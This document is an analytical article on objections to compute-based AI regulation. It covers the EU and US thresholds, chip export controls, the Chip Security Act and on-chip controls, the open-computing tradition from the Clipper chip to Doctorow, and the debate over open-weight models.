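# Opposition to AI regulation from open-computing and free-market movements, and the politics of compute controls

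## Compute rules and the people who object to them

Compute rules are laws and regulations that govern artificial intelligence by measuring, tracking or limiting computing power. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later President Biden ordered companies to report their largest AI projects. The European Union's AI Act, which sets its own computing thresholds, became law in 2024. Opponents of these rules include groups that otherwise have little in common, such as free-software programmers, free-market think tanks, venture investors and chip makers. Broadly, they object that rules aimed at a handful of giant systems intrude on ordinary computing and open development, or eventually will. How fair this objection is depends a good deal on the rule in question.

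### Compute, chips and weights

"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI models, and also the chips that supply it. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to make it. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so a one followed by twenty-five zeros is 10^25. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put GPT-2, a text model that OpenAI released in 2019, at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much.

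Training a model means adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, over and over until it predicts its data well. For the largest models, this takes months on many thousands of chips. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the fixed weights to produce an answer. One answer takes little computation by comparison, although recent systems can use a great deal on a hard question by reasoning at length or making many attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the main threshold regimes in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that they all count the computation used in training and that none attaches a duty to inference.

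Some developers publish their AI models' weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify these "open-weight" models, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

The processor in a home computer works through varied instructions a few at a time. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, does huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, and data centers wire thousands of these chips together to work as one machine. There is no sharp division between consumer and AI hardware, however, because the graphics card in a gaming PC is similar to the H100. It can run a compact open-weight model quite well, but training GPT-4 on it would take more than six thousand years at 10^14 operations a second, a reasonable round figure for a good card.

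### Five kinds of rule

Reporting thresholds require a company to report to the government once its training compute passes a set amount. The first American threshold came in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the department set its own definition. The company had to describe its current and planned training, state who held the weights and how it protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

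The order also required owners of very large computing clusters, whether individuals or companies, to report each cluster's location and capacity. The rule covered any cluster that sat in one data center, had fast enough internal links, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Matching that would take a million good graphics cards. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. These provisions did not require anyone to get permission to train a model, and they set no limit on a model's size.

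President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nevertheless says it demonstrated that governments can administer this kind of reporting. That seems generous, since the order stood for less than fifteen months and Ansari also notes that no government has an independent technical means of checking the compute figures companies report.

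Identity checks apply to people who rent computing power from a cloud company. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose rules for foreign resellers of American cloud services, similar to those that require banks to know who their customers are. Resellers would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. American providers would also have had to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models capable of aiding cyberattacks. Under a narrower rule, in force since January 2026, Chinese importers of certain American AI chips must vet their customers. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026) explains that this includes customers who would only use the chips remotely, by renting time on them.

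The Chinese importers' duty is a condition attached to an export control, the oldest kind of compute rule in the modern AI debate. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sorts chips by measured performance and requires a license to ship the powerful ones to restricted destinations. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. Objectors to export controls seem to have had at least one success. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to most of the world, and in May 2025 the bureau announced that it would withdraw the rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* links that decision to the controversy over the rule, and adds that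 the bureau had still not formally removed the text from the federal code.

A more intrusive idea is to build the control into the chip. A chip might report its location, count its own operations, or stop working when its license expires. Little of this is ready. Ansari surveyed the engineering literature and found no working prototype of a tamper-resistant operation counter, and cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry them. The H100 has operation counters, but engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them, so a determined owner could presumably falsify the count. Location checks are closer to becoming law. They are one of several options in the Chip Security Act, a bill on exported chips that the House has added to its annual defense bill, according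 to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

Compute caps go furthest because they limit how much computing a company may do for a given purpose, even on chips it lawfully owns in its own country. In the United States they exist only as proposals. The most concrete is California's SB 27, which would let the largest developers use only a fixed percentage of their compute for advanced AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but note that it leaves the percentage blank. Some proposals for international agreements combine a cap with controls built into the chip, which would halt it after a set number of operations.

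The strength of an objection depends partly on the kind of rule. The belief that owners should have final control over their machines is a direct reason to oppose chips with built-in controls that can stop them from running, but a rather weak reason to oppose requiring companies to report billion-dollar training runs.

### The European thresholds

The EU AI Act has the most developed thresholds now in force. They apply to "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and separate an ordinary tier from one with "systemic risk".

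The systemic-risk line is 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above that amount "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", which puts it in the stricter tier. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model against deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights. A developer may argue that its model is weaker than the compute suggests, and the Commission may also place a model below the line in the stricter tier.

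The 10^23 figure is softer. It comes from Commission guidelines, which do not bind the courts, and it serves as a rule of thumb for recognizing a general-purpose model in the first place: more than 10^23 FLOP of training, and the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission equates this with a model of about a billion parameters and a large dataset, which is small by current standards. The duties are correspondingly lighter:

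- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to businesses that build on the model
- adopt a copyright policy
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

A developer who releases a model under a genuinely free license, with public weights and no charge, is exempt from the documentation duties and doesn't need a representative, but must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. A person who modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and few hobbyists will come near that. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Developers whose models were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

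American state lawmakers have mostly kept Biden's figure of 10^26. It appears in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and in the later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 imposes its most extensive duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

One graphics card working at 10^14 operations a second, with every practical obstacle assumed away, would need the following times to reach each amount.

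| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21 | GPT-2 | about 8 months |
| 10^23 | EU guideline for general-purpose models; Biden order's line for biological data | about 32 years |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | about 3,200 years |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | about 6,300 years |
| 10^26 | Biden order's general reporting line | about 32,000 years |

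So nobody will exceed the higher thresholds at home by accident. But a hundred such cards would reach the 10^23 guideline in about four months, and a university laboratory or a small company can afford that many.

Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. Ansari cites a figure that the training compute of leading models has doubled roughly every six months. At that pace, a threshold set exactly at the frontier would be a tenth of the frontier within two years. GPT-4 had passed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 before the Act became law. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology develops, but it was still 10^25 in September 2026.

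### Who objects, and who dislikes AI

Four groups make most of the case against compute rules. Defenders of open computing believe people should be able to run any program on machines they own and control what those machines do, so they object above all to chips built to report on their owners or stop working. Open developers, the programmers and researchers who publish code and model weights, fear duties that a large company can meet but a volunteer who has publicly released a model cannot. Free-market groups regard computing as a matter of property and free expression, and some want a legal "right to compute" that government could restrict only for strong reasons. Accelerationists, who think that AI should develop as fast as possible and that slowing it does net harm, are joined by much of the AI industry, which objects to the cost and delay and often adds that the biggest firms favor rules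 that burden smaller rivals.

The groups overlap, but they do not always object to the same thing. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The draft classed models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, and Sacks argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, which also allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies. A higher threshold might therefore answer his objection, but it would be unlikely to satisfy someone who rejects compute thresholds on principle. The industry is also divided, since one of its leading companies wrote the draft.

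Other people dislike AI itself. They worry about their jobs, their electricity bills, the data center going up nearby or machines that escape human control, and many of them want more regulation. Journalists and campaigners use "backlash" for both this discontent and the opposition to AI rules, which is confusing because the two often push lawmakers in opposite directions. The wider discontent has already reached Congress. St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that in September 2026 the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from data center costs, while no vote on broader AI regulation was in sight.

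In the 2026 Reagan National Defense Survey, 57% of respondents supported one kind of compute rule, strict government limits on selling the most advanced American AI chips to China, and 36% opposed it, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The question concerns China at least as much as computing, so the result is weak evidence of how the public sees compute rules for companies at home.

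## The open-computing view that owners should control their machines

Defenders of open computing developed their case in disputes over copyright and wiretapping, well before anyone proposed to regulate AI through compute.

In 1997 Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded the free-software movement, published *The Right to Read*, a short story set around 2047. A student wants to lend his computer to a classmate, but his textbooks are on it, and letting someone else read them is a crime. Software records who opens each book and reports it to a licensing office. Only licensed programmers may have debuggers, tools for inspecting a running program, because anyone with a debugger could get around the monitoring software. The reasoning about debuggers is hard to fault, even if the textbook rules may seem far-fetched. If a law relies on a machine to restrict what its owner does, lawmakers will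 sooner or later have to restrict the tools the owner could use to change the machine. Congress did something like this in 1998, when the Digital Millennium Copyright Act banned most tools for breaking copy protection.

### From the Clipper chip to trusted computing

The US government had already tried to put a control of its own into private hardware. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had a secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of it. Investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could collect both halves. With every call, the phone sent a short block of data that agents could use to identify the chip and recover the key to that conversation. The chip at the other end would not decrypt the call unless the block passed a check.

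The check was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possibilities. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about forty minutes on the hardware he tested. The user could then use the chip's strong encryption without giving the government a way to decrypt the messages.

By 1996 the project was dead. Blaze's discovery embarrassed its backers, but poor sales probably did more to kill it. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, encryption software without a government key was already circulating, and foreign customers had little reason to want a phone that American agents could tap. The public was hostile too: in a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80% of respondents opposed the chip once they had heard what it did. (A parallel fight over exporting encryption software went to the courts, which began to treat code as speech.)

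Opponents of chip controls still cite Clipper, although it is a weaker precedent than they often suggest. Companies that want the best AI chips have few alternatives, and a legal mandate, unlike Clipper, would not depend on sales. Clipper is a better precedent on technical grounds, because the country's leading codebreaking agency designed the chip in secret and an outsider still defeated its main safeguard in little more than a year.

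In March 2002 Senator Fritz Hollings tried to make copy protection compulsory. His bill would have banned the sale of digital media devices without approved copy protection, and it defined these devices so broadly that it covered practically every personal computer. Manufacturers and copyright owners would have had a year to agree on a standard, and if they failed, the Federal Communications Commission would have helped to impose one. The bill never reached a vote. Programmers hated it, but so did large technology companies, whose opposition presumably counted for more in the Senate.

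Some of the same companies were meanwhile planning a related system called trusted computing. A chip on the motherboard takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine starts. It can then send a signed report of those fingerprints to an outside company, which may refuse to deliver a film or open a file unless the software is on its approved list. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, wrote the best-known critique, which noted that people had nicknamed the chip "Fritz" after the senator. He objected that the owner could not alter the report, so the machine would protect software makers and film studios against its own owner. He predicted that companies would use the system to lock in customers and that someone would eventually use it to delete documents remotely.

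Anderson was about half right. Microsoft has required a chip of this kind for Windows 11 since 2021, and most phones and game consoles run only software their makers have approved. But the owner of an ordinary PC can still install another operating system, and the chip is most commonly used to protect the key that encrypts the owner's disk. The same hardware can serve the owner or restrict them, and how it is used later depends on decisions the owner doesn't make.

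### Doctorow's argument

The writer Cory Doctorow (2011) connected these episodes through a four-step argument in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Berlin.

1. A general-purpose computer can run any program that anyone can write.
2. Nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except one forbidden program.
3. To enforce a ban on a program, the computer must therefore carry other software that watches for it, and the owner must be unable to find or remove that software.
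4. A computer that can hide software from its owner can hide an attacker's software as well, so everyone becomes less secure.

The first step is standard computer science. Doctorow later called it "an iron law of nature" in the talk *Dead canary in the coalmine*. The second step is also sound if read strictly. A programmer can rewrite a program in endless ways without changing what it does, so a list of forbidden files is easy to evade. A theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 also rules out any general procedure for working out what an arbitrary program will do. A games console avoids the problem by running only programs its maker has signed, but it is then no longer a general-purpose computer for the person who bought it.

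In 2021 Nvidia wanted to keep its gaming cards for gamers, so it shipped the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum cryptocurrency mining and cut its speed by about half. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the restriction, and by May 2022 a mining company was offering software that restored full speed. The limiter slowed some miners for a while, which may have been all Nvidia needed, but a government trying to stop a dangerous program would need more than a partial, temporary slowdown.

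Sony BMG's music CDs gave Doctorow a good example for the fourth step. In 2005 the company sold millions of discs that secretly installed copy protection on customers' computers. The software hid itself by concealing any file whose name began with a certain string of characters, and within weeks of its exposure, criminals were hiding their own malicious programs by giving them names that began the same way. An abstract of the talk, reproduced in Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning*, warns of a future of "ubiquitous malware" if this becomes the normal way to regulate computers.

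Doctorow expected that some banned programs would alarm even him, and that copyright was a small matter beside what would follow. Williamson (2012), in *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*, highlighted his description of the copyright wars as "a skirmish". AI fits that prediction rather well. Doctorow wanted owners to be able to inspect their devices and stop any process running on them, according to a follow-up essay that the German journalist Markus Beckedahl quoted.

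The third step is the weak point, because a law can forbid something without making it impossible. Fraud is illegal, yet no legislature requires a fraud detector in every computer. Instead, police investigate fraud and courts punish it. Doctorow's "must" holds only where a government wants to prevent an act on millions of machines that it can't watch in any other way. That was true of copying music, but governments have other ways to watch the largest AI training runs, which take place at a small number of sites that draw enormous amounts of power and employ people who can testify.

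EFF-Austin's *Not a war on computing* raised a different objection, arguing that the real change was the movement of storage and heavy processing from personal machines to the cloud, which it considered not all bad apart from the privacy problems. This seems important for AI, because a student who rents an H100 by the hour doesn't have an owner's control over it, and the owner is usually a large corporation. Owner control of the biggest AI chips therefore directly protects companies such as Microsoft or Amazon, and it protects individuals only if controls that begin in data centers would otherwise spread to machines that people own.

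### Counting operations and controlling chips

Doctorow's argument barely applies to a compute threshold. His second step concerns telling one program from another, and a FLOP count does not depend on which program is running. Manufacturers can build a computer with a meter, or a slower computer, but a reporting rule requires neither. The company adds up the operations it used and sends the government a number, as it would for its taxes, and nothing in its machines works against it. Someone may still object to the bureaucracy, either because of the cost of the form or because they distrust the agency that receives it.

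The difficulty comes when the government wants to check the number. Ansari reviewed several methods, which vary widely in how much they intrude on the owner. The least intrusive uses records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. Officials could also use classifiers, programs that guess whether a cluster is training an AI model from signals such as power draw and network traffic. In cooperative conditions, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against a developer who disguises the work, and Doctorow's second step gives good reason to expect that a determined developer would fool them.

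On-chip controls go furthest. One design that Ansari describes puts up to 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip. Every block checks for a valid license and controls some of the circuits that the chip needs to work, and an allowance runs down as the chip computes. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. The result would be almost exactly the machine that Doctorow warned about. The owner could not remove the control, and anyone who stole the license-signing key, or compelled its holder to cooperate, might be able to affect every chip that depended on it.

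Defenders of open computing can therefore accept that today's thresholds do not cover their machines and still worry about enforcement. But that worry concerns a further decision, which lawmakers can refuse to make. Tax authorities also distrust self-reported figures, and they mostly manage with audits and penalties.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and gaming hardware

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 regulated sales of advanced chips, and Nvidia described it as a threat to ordinary computing. The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy the chips with few restrictions, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained largely cut off. All other countries faced licensing and limits on the total computing power each could receive. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but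 exempted open-weight models.

On the day of the announcement, Nvidia complained that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". The complaint had some merit. The export rules exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, but only below a performance ceiling. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, had been above that ceiling since October 2023, and the company had made a slower version for China. In the 1990s, too, ordinary computers had become fast enough to exceed fixed export limits.

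The complaint was misleading, however, about what the Diffusion Rule would do to a gamer or a small laboratory. Under a low-volume exception, a buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without an individual license, or about 5,000 RTX 4090s by the same performance formula. The rule neither affected what Americans could own nor required software on anyone's machine. It did threaten Nvidia's sales of data-center chips to most countries.

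In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to a second tier. These commercial and diplomatic objections prevailed, and the principle that owners should control their computers played no visible part in the decision.

### Tracking exported chips

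A few days before that announcement, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill that does raise the principle. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling. A company in a permitted country can buy chips lawfully and then send them on to China, and the seller may never find out. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial, quotes the House select committee on China, which regards smuggling as one way China is trying to close the gap in AI.

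The first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before they went abroad. One way to verify a chip's location is to have a server at a known place send it a challenge and measure how long it takes to reply with a signature that only that chip can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within four milliseconds of sending the challenge, the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away and cannot be in China.

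Timing a chip's replies gives its rough location without a satellite receiver, often precisely enough to tell one country from another. A slow reply proves little, since an ordinary network fault can cause a delay. The method also fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and leaves another device in Malaysia to reply in its place.

This exchange does not require the server to be able to stop the chip, and supporters of the bill are right to treat location and shutdown as separate functions. But the first version of the bill went beyond location. It told the Commerce Department to study "workload verification", which means checking what kind of work a chip is doing, and methods to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the department then found further mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them within two years, and Congress would not have needed to vote again.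 The bill also covered chips by their export category, with no separate exemption for consumer hardware.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued against this version on security grounds. Chip makers sell the same models at home and abroad, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the location of chips in American military or business systems. A feature for altering smuggled chips would be worse, because the attacker might use it to disable chips that nobody had smuggled. This argument restates Doctorow's fourth step in terms of national security, and I think few security engineers would dispute it for a remote shutdown feature. It is weaker against a location check but still has some force, because the location of a military data center is sensitive and any software that replies to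 outside servers gives attackers something to probe.

### Nvidia's statement and its interests

On August 5, 2025, Nvidia made this argument in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no such features and should not have them. He argued that such a built-in control creates a single point of failure for everyone who relies on the hardware, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He also rejected the comparison with features that let owners locate or wipe their phones remotely, because those are optional and the user controls them.

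Nvidia had commercial reasons to publish this. Less than a week earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. No Chinese customer would want hardware that the US government could switch off. Effective tracking might also reveal that some of Nvidia's chips ended up in places where it could not lawfully sell them. The company had no general commitment to owner control, since it had sold gaming cards with a limiter on cryptocurrency mining.

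These interests are a reason to check Nvidia's claims, but they don't make its argument wrong. Blaze and Anderson, who didn't sell chips, had made similar points. The argument about a single point of failure is strong against kill switches. Reber's contrast with phones also identifies what defenders of open computing care about, which is whether the owner can turn the feature off. The statement was much less informative about location checks, which the bill actually required.

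Nvidia's position on whether such checks can work has been less clear. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By then Nvidia had announced optional software that lets data-center operators monitor their chips, including their location. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is secondhand, but together with the optional software it makes infeasibility look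 like the industry's weakest objection.

Companies on the other side have interests too. Jared Perlo (2026) reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that a group of businesses that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill in June 2026. They could reasonably expect more customers if it passed.

### What the bill now allows

In response to the open-computing objection, supporters point out that a location check need not include remote shutdown and that Congress can limit the requirement to data-center chips. Later versions of the bill clearly limit it to those chips but only partly exclude remote shutdown.

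The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text dated July 15, 2025, already contained both limits. Nvidia's public statement came three weeks later, so it cannot have produced them, although earlier lobbying may have. An amendment offered in the House that August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) still required location verification specifically. The fuller text that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), requires only a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

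| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported products in listed export categories | Exported products in listed categories that are designed or marketed for data centers |
| Basic requirement | Location verification | A way to detect diversion, such as audits, attestations or location pings |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Study of workload checks and of ways to alter smuggled chips | Required | Not listed |
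| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | No provision | No instruction to require them, but no ban |

The limit to data-center chips is firm because it is in the bill's definition of what it covers, which also excludes ordinary central processors. The requirements apply only to chips that are exported or change hands abroad. A gaming card in an American home is therefore outside the bill, and so is one in a German home, unless its maker designs or markets it for data centers. Under the June text, an exporter might not need tracking software. If the department agrees, inspectors can instead count the chips at the customer's site, or an American company that keeps secure control of them can certify that they are all there.

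The kill-switch clause would neither order nor forbid the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. It provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a restriction on where the chip will work). The same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law, and the department must still study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use of the chips. A lawyer could argue that the section doesn't authorize a kill switch, since the basic requirement is only to detect diversion, but the department may also impose enhanced mechanisms later. A plain prohibition would remove the doubt, and supporters who say they don't want remote shutdown would lose nothing by adding one.

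Even without a kill switch, defenders of open computing would dislike a provision under which the final rule may require companies to report attempts to disable or falsify a chip's security mechanism. Such reporting is unremarkable when the mechanism is an audit, but when it is tracking firmware, an owner who removes unwanted software from their own machine could be reported to the government. The department may also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. These powers apply to data-center operators in foreign countries, whose situation is far from that of Stallman's student, but the relation between the owner and the machine is the same.

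Some supporters of chip controls think the changes have gone too far. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026) examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 and objected that its inspections are "periodic" and need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also considers the deadlines much too long and assumes industry pressure extended them. The criticism of the inspections seems right to me, although the department could still choose to make them unannounced. It also shows a drawback of respecting the owner's control, since the options that intrude least on the machine rely most on people telling the truth about it.

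The narrower bill has broad support. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records a committee vote of 42 to 0. In July 2026, Senate negotiators were preparing to add it to their version of the annual defense bill with two other chip measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks. By December 9 it was in the House's final version, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to strip a similar measure from the defense bill. In 2026, support for the controls grew after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing about the diversion of chips to China.

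If the June wording survives in the final law, the Commerce Department will have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose and a year to issue a final rule. It could require only audits and attestations, which would leave the chips unchanged, or it could require firmware that takes commands from a server the chip's owner does not control.

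## The open-development view that anyone should be able to build and share models

Open developers care more about control of the model than of the chip. They believe anyone should be free to train a model, publish its weights and build on weights that others have published. Hardly any laws forbid this, but they fear that lawmakers with companies like OpenAI in mind will write a rule that doesn't mention open source and that developers can't obey once a model is public.

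### Duties that outlast publication

A closed model runs on servers that its maker controls, and customers use it over the internet. The maker can read their requests, close their accounts or turn the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic had to turn off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use them. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

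Anthropic could not have complied if it had published the weights, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Open-source groups fought a requirement in California's SB 1047 that developers be able to shut a model down. Meeting such a requirement is routine for a closed company, but an open developer can meet it only if the law is limited to the copies the developer still controls.

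A duty to police users raises the same difficulty. A company with a closed model can ask customers who they are and watch for people who want help writing malware, but a publisher of model weights sees a download count at most. The publisher could require identification before each download, but the first person to repost the file would defeat the check. An article in Just Security objected that such identity checks would destroy the core of open access.

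The hardest duty for open developers to meet is answering for modified copies. People adapt open models by training them a little further, called fine-tuning, which can also remove a model's safeguards. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China put the cost of removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing time. If an H100 rents for three dollars an hour, $3,000 pays for a thousand hours, or about 1.4 × 10^21 operations at a realistic speed. That is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 and about a seventieth of the EU's lowest threshold, so a rule based on training compute would not cover it. A law that held the original developer responsible would make it answer for work it did not do and could not see. A large company might accept the risk and insure against it, but a university laboratory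 would probably stop publishing.

Many other duties don't raise this problem. A developer can test a model before release, write a safety plan and summarize the training data whether or not it then publishes the weights. The objection is strong against duties that continue after publication, so lawmakers could follow a fairly simple rule and tie each duty to something the developer still controls.

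### The case before 2026

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early and full version of the argument in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which responded to proposals to license the largest models. He compared general-purpose models to computers or pen and paper, whose makers cannot promise that nobody will misuse them. Requiring that promise, he argued, would in practice keep the full models from the public. Some people would still have them, including the company's staff, its government and anyone who stole them, and they would have far more power than people with only the limited access a company sells. Howard thought this could undo the Enlightenment's spread of knowledge beyond a small elite. He preferred rules on harmful uses to rules on development.

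His argument assumes that people with wide access to models can use them to defend themselves against a powerful few who have the same models. Wide access protects people much less if the models make attack easy and leave defense hard.

On October 31, 2023, the day before the first international AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park in England, Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signers, who included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted that people could misuse open models and pointed out that the same was true of closed ones. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The statement was short and offered little evidence, but it showed governments that well-known researchers disagreed about how to reduce the risks.

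Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues supplied a better test in February 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked about "marginal risk", the risk an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst using their method has to

- name a specific threat
- establish how serious it already is without open models
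- establish how well existing defenses work
- show what open models add
- judge how easily society could defend against the addition
- state the assumptions and uncertainties

If a model explains how to write a fraudulent email, for example, the analyst must ask whether the fraudster could already write one, and whether spam filters would stop it anyway. The researchers applied the test to published studies and found that those on cyberattacks and bioweapons did not establish whether there was a marginal risk. They regarded fake sexual images as a clearer case, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce.

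The test can miss gradual change. Each new open model may add only a little to the one before it, so a regulator who always compares new models with last month's may never find a reason to act, even if the total change over two years is large.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, adopted the same approach in July 2024, after Biden's order asked it to advise on open weights. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, and that the government should collect more evidence and be ready to act on it. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the agency's report, warned that rival countries could use American open models to improve their military and intelligence services. Two years later, the U.S. government was more worried about Americans using Chinese open models.

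### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced a model, Kimi K3, and promised to publish its weights on July 27. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that early rankings put K3 third on one general index, second on another and first on a test of website programming. Moonshot acknowledged that the best closed models were still ahead. British and American government testers jointly found that K3 was significantly worse than other frontier models at hacking, the area that worried officials most, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But K3 was cheap, and most of the other capable open models were Chinese too.

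Within days, reporters learned that the Trump administration might ban such models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four measures that officials had already considered the year before. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a license. The others were an official warning against Chinese models, supply-chain rules, and an order making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted the models. Officials who opposed AI regulation had stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left.

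The investor David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that those laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both had a role, and Anthropic denied ever asking for a ban on open weights.

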